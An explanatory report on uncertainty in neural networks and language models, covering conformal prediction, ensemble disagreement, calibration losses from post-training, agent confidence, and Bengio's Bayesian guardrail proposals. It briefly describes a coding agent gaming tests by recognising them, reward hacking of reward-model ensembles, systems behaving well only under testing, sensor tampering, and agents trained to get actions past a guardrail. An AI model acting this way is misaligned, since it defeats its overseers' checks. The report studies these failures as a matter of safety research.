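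For example, suppose nine calibration photographs have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and the target is 80%. The position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70, and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. If the network gives a new photograph 0.55 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.10 for "fox", the set is {cat, dog}.

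The proof assumes that the new photograph is exchangeable with the nine others, so its true label's score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The score is therefore among the lowest eight with probability 8/10, and whenever it is, the set contains the true label.

*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) emphasises that this argument does not require a good network. Conformal prediction keeps its guarantee for a poor network by producing large sets. If a network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 whatever the photograph shows, every score is 0.9 and the set always contains all ten classes, so the guarantee holds but the sets are useless.

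The probability in the guarantee also averages over the random draw of calibration cases, so the long-run coverage of any one threshold may be higher or lower than the target. With a target of 80%, the standard deviation of that coverage across possible calibration sets is 12 percentage points for nine calibration cases and 1.3 points for 999.

### Why the guarantee says nothing about one input

The guaranteed rate is an average over inputs. Suppose that 90% of photographs show daytime scenes and 10% show night scenes, and that the sets contain the right label for 99% of the daytime photographs but only 9% of the night ones. The average is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.90, so the method meets a 90% guarantee while failing on 91% of night photographs. If night scenes later make up half the inputs, exchangeability no longer holds, and coverage drops to 54%.

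*Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) states that once we learn anything else related to the input, such as the time of day or a patient's age, the guarantee no longer applies to the cases that share that detail. Individual sets can even be visibly wrong. In the example with nine photographs, a new photograph with label probabilities of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 gets an empty set.

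*probly* measured the gap on datasets where several people labelled each image. The share of people who chose each label roughly estimates that label's true probability, so one can check whether each image's set covers at least 90% of the probability. The table shows the range across four conformal methods, all targeting 90%.

| Dataset | Average coverage | Images with at least 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
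| Mouse bone | 90% | 74–79% |
| MRI quality | 86–92% | 72–81% |
| Synthetic | 89–90% | 61–64% |

On the synthetic images, average coverage was almost exactly right, but more than a third of the sets fell short of the target. Coverage can be improved for groups chosen in advance. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) shows that the usual threshold is the result of a regression with only a constant term. Adding terms for day and night would let the threshold differ between them. But a single photograph can't be treated as a group, because the calibration data almost never contain the same input twice.

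### Disagreement is relative to a family of networks

When the members of an ensemble disagree about an input, the training data do not determine what networks of this family, trained in this way, will predict for it. This assumes that the members represent the full range of functions in the family that fit the data.

Disagreement between networks is better evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. If two networks choose different labels for a photograph, at least one of them is wrong. D'Amour and colleagues' pairs of ResNet-50s disagreed on 16% of ImageNet photographs, so even without the correct labels, we can tell that their average error rate was at least half of that, or 8%. Their actual error rate was 24%, three times that minimum. Agreement puts no upper limit on the error, because both networks can choose the same wrong label.

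Researchers dispute whether disagreement among hypotheses is the right measure of epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a learner that has ruled out all but two hypotheses, one that gives an outcome a probability of 0 and one that gives it a probability of 1. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the two hypotheses disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many hypotheses remain. A third approach measures how far the input lies from the training data, so its result in this example depends on where those data were.

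Whether an error counts as aleatoric depends on the model as well as on the available information. When a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve, part of the error remains no matter how many points are collected. Under some definitions this remaining error is aleatoric, because no straight line can remove it, while under others it is epistemic, because a more flexible model could. A team using the first kind of definition might dismiss an error as noise when a larger network would fix it.

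In practice, aleatoric and epistemic estimates often carry nearly the same information. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for many methods. The aleatoric estimates were about as good for detecting unfamiliar images as the epistemic estimates, which are meant for that purpose.

### Pairs of values that cannot occur

Part of this overlap comes from the arithmetic of the entropy split. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) showed that under this split, some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are impossible for a finite ensemble, whatever its members predict.

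If two networks each assign probability 1 to one of two classes, aleatoric uncertainty is zero. Epistemic uncertainty can then only be 0, if they predict the same class, or log 2 = 0.693, if they predict different classes. With five such networks, the predictions can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the only possible values are 0, 0.500 and 0.673.

To get a value in between, at least one network must be unsure, and its entropy then counts as aleatoric. Christensen and colleagues proved for two classes that aleatoric uncertainty is lowest for a given total when all the networks but one are certain. For more classes this is still a conjecture, which their simulations support. With two classes, the minimum is the entropy of the unsure network's prediction divided by the number of networks, N. It can't exceed (log 2)/N, so the impossible combinations all have aleatoric uncertainty below that value.

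The table applies this to two networks. One gives the first class a probability of 1, and the other gives the second class a probability of s. Each row shows the largest share of the total uncertainty that can be epistemic.

| s | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.216 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 0.163 | 0.036 | 18% |
| 0.01 | 0.028 | 0.0035 | 11% |
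| 0.001 | 0.0040 | 0.0003 | 8% |

When two networks are both nearly certain of the same class, most of their total uncertainty must be aleatoric, even if that total uncertainty comes entirely from a difference between them. With ten networks and the same total uncertainty as in the last row, the epistemic share can be at most 27%.

Christensen and colleagues use this to explain part of the collapse in epistemic uncertainty that Fellaji and Pennerath reported. Larger networks make more confident predictions, which moves them towards the bottom of the table. In their own tests on small images, the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest networks and rose as they added members to the ensemble. This explains only the change in share, not why confidence grows or whether it is justified. Larger networks were also better at detecting unfamiliar images in these tests, even though both kinds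 of uncertainty shrank, so a falling epistemic score doesn't by itself mean that a network is worse.

### Four uncertainties in a language model

Someone who asks how certain a language model is about the year a bridge opened could mean any of four quantities. Uncertainty over the next token is the spread of probability over the first word of the answer, such as "It", "The" or "1932". Much of this spread comes from different ways of phrasing the same answer. Uncertainty over meaning is the spread over the years that complete answers give. Stated confidence is a number, such as "90%", that the model writes when asked for one, and it is generated text like the rest of the answer. Uncertainty over weights is how much the answer would vary among networks that fit the training data equally well.

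The first three can all be measured with one weight setting, so they can't show what other, equally good networks would have answered. A model can give the same year every time because of an accident of its training run.

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over the meaning of an answer. To calculate it, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question, used a language model to group the answers that imply each other, and took the entropy over the groups. If ten differently worded answers all give 1932, the semantic entropy is zero, whereas counting each wording as a separate answer would give log 10 = 2.30. If six answers give 1932 and four give 1933, the semantic entropy is 0.67.

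In tests on 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer being true reached 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity reached 0.687, and did worse on questions from a different dataset than the one it was trained on.

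The grouping can go wrong. In one case it separated answers giving the full date of 1 October 1998 from answers giving only the year, so a correct answer looked uncertain. More basically, the method finds only errors that vary from sample to sample. Farquhar and colleagues say that it doesn't help when a model has learned a common misconception or gives false answers because training rewarded them. In both cases all ten answers may agree, which makes the semantic entropy zero.

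### Calibration before and after post-training

A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually by training on example conversations and then on ratings or rewards. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to compare six open models from 2024 and 2025 before and after post-training. It measures a model's confidence by the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters.

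| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

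Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. Calibration error rose by 0.158 on average, and 0.131 of that remained when the researchers prompted the assistant like a base model, without the chat format, so most of the increase comes from the training itself rather than the format.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why base models are calibrated. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to each of a set of questions, and those answers are right 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce its loss by about 0.02 nats per question if there are two possible answers. Training on text should produce such an easy improvement, as long as the model can predict its answer before it starts writing.

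Training for reward has no such effect. If one answer is right with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.4, a model that gives them at those rates is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while a model that always gives the first is right 60% of the time. Reward therefore pushes the model's confidence in the first answer towards 100%. Benchmark scoring can add to this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score.

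Nakkiran and colleagues tested their account on open-ended questions in over 650 evaluations, measuring confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers that had the same meaning. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with under a billion weights. In one family, a model trained further on example conversations stayed fairly well calibrated, but its calibration was much worse after it was then trained on people's preferences between answers. This fits the theory, since training on examples uses the same loss as training on text.

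Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering, but they became underconfident. On school maths problems, the most common sampled answer was almost always right even when it led the others only slightly, so it can be very reliable even when the samples disagree. The theory predicts some loss of calibration here because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

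### Stated confidence

If post-training distorts a model's probabilities, an alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this for each of the four options in turn. When the models gave a percentage, the average calibration error was 0.39 before post-training and 0.61 after. These errors aren't comparable with those in the table, because three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that gives every option high confidence has a very large calibration error.

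In a more informative second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion, then asked for its confidence. Stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer was presented as the model's own, and ratings in words such as "high" were 27 points higher on the same scale. The question, answer and weights were identical, so a difference in evidence can't explain the gap. Presenting the answer as the user's also reduced the calibration error, by 0.18 for percentages, so it is an easy partial remedy.

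*BaseCal* (2026) instead uses signals from the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence. Both remedies adjust the scale of the confidence without adding information about questions on which the base model was confidently wrong.

### Agents

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down for agents, which are language models that take many steps towards a goal, calling tools and exchanging messages with users. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. More training couldn't settle the date from that message alone, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the agent can ask which country the user means, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. If the user doesn't know or stops replying, it becomes aleatoric again. The label depends on what the agent will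 do next, even though the network and the data stay the same.

Such cases are common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a dataset of Google searches were ambiguous in some way. They propose treating missing information as its own category and studying when an agent should ask for it. They also propose that agents explain which possibilities remain open instead of giving a single number. They accept that the old terms are still useful for training, especially for choosing which examples to label, and that numbers are better when another program has to act on the result. The point about labelling is doubtful, though, because *probly* found that on tabular data, choosing examples by total uncertainty consistently beat choosing them by epistemic uncertainty.

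A long task also needs a probability of overall success, which calibration at each step doesn't provide. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task that succeeds only if both steps do. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each, and multiplying gives 0.25. But if one coin toss decides both steps, so that they succeed together or fail together, the task succeeds half the time. If the second step succeeds only when the first fails, it never succeeds. In general,

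P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. The range widens with length. Twenty steps that each succeed 95% of the time give a product of 36%, while the true chance of finishing without an error could be anything from 0 to 95%.

Early mistakes tend to cause later ones, which makes ρ positive and the product of the step confidences too low. If that product is still far too high for an agent, its confidences at individual steps may be too high. The formula assumes that one failed step ruins the task, so it doesn't apply to agents that notice a failure and try again.

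Lin and colleagues also ran four models as agents on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Pooling all the steps made calibration look better than it was, because overconfidence appeared only late in the tasks. This is the same problem as in the two-hospital example, with early and late steps in place of the hospitals.

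In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested whether uncertainty methods designed for single answers also work for agents, using five models and four sets of customer-service and other tool-use tasks. The probability of the words in an agent's first action predicted success with AUROCs from 0.23 to 0.69, depending on the model and the tasks. An AUROC below 0.5 means that runs with higher confidence scores failed more often. Among the methods that needed little computation, asking the model to judge its own finished run was best in most settings. Running each task three more times and checking whether the outcomes matched was often better, but took about four times the computation. No method was reliable across all models and task sets, although some of the variation is chance, since the smallest set had only 50 tasks.

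A task also can't always be rerun. Once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file, it can't draw a second sample from the same starting point unless someone has built a safe copy of its environment.

### Reasons and aims

An uncertainty estimate is about a particular event, such as "this label is correct" or "the tests will pass", and gives no information about why the network produced its output. For example, a coding agent might make a program pass its tests either by fixing a fault or by adding code that recognises the tests. A forecast of 95% that the tests will pass may be perfectly calibrated in both cases. The network that relied on ink marks around skin lesions could also have been well calibrated on photographs with ink marks.

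Testing that network on a cancerous lesion without ink would distinguish between the two explanations of its success. It is harder to test a system's aims this way, because the inputs on which a well-meaning system would behave differently from one that only behaves well under testing may not occur in any test.

In the University of Oxford's *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024), Farquhar says that AI fails most dangerously when a system does something bad confidently and systematically, and that semantic entropy doesn't detect consistent mistakes. An agent that reliably pursues the wrong goal would give the same result with high confidence on every rerun. Bounding the probability that its next action does harm requires hypotheses about what counts as harm and what the action would cause, and a spread of possible answers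 doesn't contain these.

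## Whether an AI system that keeps many hypotheses would be safer

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build an AI system that keeps a posterior over explanations of the world and uses it to check the actions that another AI system proposes. This check, known as a guardrail, would reject an action if any plausible explanation predicted harm. Bengio leads this work at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded.

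### The cautious oracle

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. The committee's average forecast of harm can be too low, because the member with the correct theory may be in the minority. The highest forecast can't be too low, but if the committee relied on it, a high forecast from even the least plausible theory would be enough to block an action. The paper therefore takes each theory's plausibility into account.

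Suppose that three theories remain after the system has seen the data.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 |

The Bayesian model average is the sum of the last column, 0.029. Bengio and colleagues' product rule instead selects the theory with the largest product, which is B, and uses its probability of harm, 0.2. If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior. From then on, the product rule can't underestimate harm. The selected theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and its posterior is no larger, so its probability of harm must be at least as high. But nobody knows when the true theory has reached the highest posterior. If C is true and the data haven't yet shown it, the rule gives 0.2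 for an action that is certain to do harm.

An agent's data aren't independent draws, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior and shortlist each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm on the shortlist. In the table, an α of 0.05 keeps A and B and gives a harm probability of 0.2, while an α of 0.005 also keeps C and gives 1.

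The guarantee relies on a property of Bayes' rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. So if

α < δ × (prior of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always on the shortlist, and the guardrail never underestimates harm. The proofs assume a countable set of theories that includes the true one, with a prior above zero, and an exact posterior.

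### The cost of caution

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The rewards depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits, so there were 1,024 possible theories, all equally probable at the start. A reward above a certain threshold made the machine explode, which ended the game. They compared the two rules with a guardrail that used the averaged probability of harm and with one that used the true theory.

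The shortlist guardrail rarely rejected an action when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. As α approached 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little reward. At values in between, it performed about as well as the averaged probability, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. A 95% guarantee in this experiment requires an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is in the overcautious range.

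The problem gets worse with richer sets of theories. Bengio favours priors that halve with each extra bit needed to describe a theory. If the true theory takes 100 bits, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰, and a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 4 × 10⁻³². Almost any theory that the data haven't decisively ruled out could then be enough to block an action. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor could show the agent harmless ways to act.

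Keeping several theories can still help where committing to one would be dangerous. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the sensors record it. The two make the same predictions as long as the sensors work, so no amount of ordinary data favours either. A system that had settled on the second theory would predict no harm from disabling the sensors. If it had kept both, it could reject the first attempt to disable them, provided the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harm.

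### A posterior over theories instead of weights

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) develop the idea into a research plan for what they call Scientist AI. One component generates theories of cause and effect, written in natural or formal language, with probabilities that approximate the posterior. Another answers questions by averaging over these theories. They contrast this with most earlier Bayesian deep learning, which put the posterior over a network's weights. In their plan, a single network with one weight setting generates many hypotheses about the world.

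Proponents mainly argue that a system that keeps many hypotheses would be less overconfident. If two equally good explanations disagree about whether an action will do harm, ordinary training may settle on the one that predicts none, whereas a Bayesian system would report a substantial risk. Ambiguous instructions raise the same problem. The proposed guardrail estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold.

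Keeping many hypotheses makes a system safer only if it finds the relevant ones. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. A theory that the network never generates has no influence on the average, and the theories it does generate may all wrongly imply that an action is safe. Bengio and colleagues propose including every theory that scientists have already put forward, but this wouldn't help with a danger nobody has thought of. The network may also estimate the probabilities badly. They call this computational uncertainty, because more computation could reduce it without more data, and they would allow for it by using stricter thresholds.

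### The 2026 safety argument

A guardrail is no use if the system behind it has aims of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the training it proposes is unlikely to produce such a system. The predictor would learn from records that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it estimates what is true instead of imitating what people say. Its training would never reward it for the effects its predictions have on the world.

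They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its own guardrail, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount. They prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most C × R, or one in a million. The proof assumes that C is finite and takes a few lines. Showing that C × R is small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues offer informal arguments for this but no measurements.

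They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, serious harm requires a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, there is much less reason to think R is tiny. If 1% of predictors wrongly treat a certain style of conversation as harmless, and this one error causes all 10,000 approvals, then the probability of all 10,000 mistakes is 1%.

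The theorem also measures harm by the posterior's own predictions, not by what would really happen. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a system that uses the exact posterior may approve a harmful action without violating the theorem. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and treat how well the posterior predicts hazards as a separate question.

AI systems that keep many hypotheses also only partly solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a system to report what it knows instead of what people would say. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that a partial solution is enough, because such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. This is plausible if training comes close to its target, but sceptics worry that a network could match the target on everything anyone checks and not elsewhere.

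### Why ensembles might do as well

Some AI safety researchers doubt that the Bayesian part of the plan adds much. If training a network is roughly like drawing a sample from the posterior, a deep ensemble already gives several samples, and anyone can make it more cautious by lowering the threshold for rejecting an action. They also think a single large network is much like an ensemble, so posterior samples would differ little and a few would be enough. Bayes' rule also doesn't guarantee good predictions on unfamiliar inputs or rule out rare failures, since both depend on the prior.

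Defenders of Bengio's approach reply that trained networks don't reliably keep track of all the plausible alternatives. When several patterns fit the training data, a network often relies on one of them and makes confident errors once that pattern no longer holds. These defenders doubt that an ensemble of five networks helps much. An explicit posterior might cover the alternatives with less computation, and people could read and change its prior.

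Each side is partly right about the network that relied on ink marks around skin lesions. The defenders are right that an ensemble would miss that problem, but a posterior over the weights of the same kind of network would miss it too. A system that wrote out its theories could list "the marks predict cancer" and "the shape of the lesion predicts cancer" separately, and keep both. Its advantage would come from having a different kind of hypothesis, and an ensemble of systems that reasoned with such theories might have the same advantage.

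The claim that one network is like an ensemble gives the sceptics less support than it seems to, because the evidence for implicit ensembles is mixed and, even if they exist, the network outputs only the average of their predictions. Suppose one sub-model in 100 assigns a probability of 1 to an action doing harm and the others assign 0. The network outputs 0.01, just as it would if every sub-model had assigned 0.01. A guardrail that sees only this output can't detect whether any plausible hypothesis predicts harm.

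### What agreement among N members can rule out

The sceptics also make a quantitative claim. If the members of an ensemble are independent samples from the posterior, their reports limit what the full Bayesian average could be, down to a probability of about 1/N for N members. They base this on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of N independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value. If every member reports zero probability of harm, then with 95% confidence the posterior average is at most

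√(ln 20 / 2N).

If N independent posterior samples all give zero risk, the posterior average risk p is at most about 3/N for large N, at 95% confidence. No sample can give a risk above 1, so at least a share p of posterior samples must give a nonzero risk. The probability that all N samples give zero is therefore at most (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/N). A bound that shrinks as 1/√N would be too loose to show this.

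| Members | 1/N | Hoeffding limit | Direct limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.003 |

So the claim is about right, though not for the reason given. Even if all ten members of an ensemble predict no harm, the posterior probability of harm could still be as high as about one in four. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million members. Unlikely theories are also hard to find by sampling. It takes about 60,000 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing a theory that holds 0.00005 of the posterior. A small ensemble is therefore not a reliable guardrail against very improbable disasters, and an explicit search for cautious theories could in principle do better.

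The sceptics answer that such small probabilities wouldn't be useful anyway. One hypothesis that fits the training data is that people will call an outcome harmful whenever they don't understand it. It is wrong but not wildly implausible, and it predicts harm for every action too complicated for people to follow. A guardrail that took it into account would block much of what makes an advanced AI system useful. Bengio and colleagues found the same overcaution with the slot machine, and neither side has a solution.

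All these limits apply to the chance of harm calculated from the posterior, which is the real chance only if the posterior is right. They also require independent samples, and networks that share part of their training are not independent.

### Reward models that share errors

Ensembles of reward models are a practical test of how much protection several models give. A reward model is a network trained on people's ratings to score a language model's answers. Developers then train the language model to get high scores, and it may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers, which is known as reward hacking. An answer that exploits one reward model's mistakes may not score well with the others, so combining several scores should help.

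*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that keeping many hypotheses, in the form of an ensemble of reward models, reduced reward hacking. Training a language model to score well with one reward model did not reliably raise its score from another trained on the same ratings, so the ratings did not fully determine what a reward model learned. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model.

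But some reward hacking remained, because all the members made similar mistakes. If every reward model overrates long answers, the language model can raise all the scores, including the lowest, by writing more. The members don't disagree about these answers, so this is an invisible error of the kind that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured in language models. Training makes the error more serious because it pushes the language model towards answers that all the reward models overrate.

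Later work has mostly looked for ensembles that need less computation or have more varied members. According to the summary in *UMM-RM* (2025), one approach saves computation by giving a single shared network several output layers. Another study found that ensembles of low-rank adapters resist reward hacking better than ensembles that differ only in their output layers. This is consistent with the advantage of separate pretraining, since in both cases ensembles do better when their members share less. None of this work shows that a larger ensemble would remove errors that every member learns from the same ratings.

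### Evidence that would decide between them

A useful experiment would measure the share of harmful actions that all members of an ensemble miss, and how that share changes as the ensemble grows. If each member missed 10% of harmful actions independently, three members would all miss only 0.1%. If the share levelled off at, for example, 2%, adding more members of the same kind would not catch the remaining actions. Researchers could then test whether a posterior over explicit theories catches them. The ensemble and the posterior should have the same computing budget. They should also block the same share of harmless actions, because a guardrail that blocks everything never misses a harmful action.

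The test should include harms that the training data leave open to two explanations, such as tampering with a sensor that had always worked. It should also include an agent trained to get its actions past the guardrail, because ordinary inputs would not reveal the weaknesses such an agent could find. If explicit theories caught harms that all the networks missed, Bengio's plan would have an advantage that ensembles could not match by adding members. If both missed the same harms, the sceptics would be right that the Bayesian machinery adds little, and researchers would do better to work on the data and the prior.

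The 2026 safety argument needs its own test. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but a search that found none might have missed them. The only experiment in the three papers is the slot machine with its 1,024 theories. There, the true theory was always on the list and the computer could calculate the posterior exactly, but neither would be true for a real guardrail.
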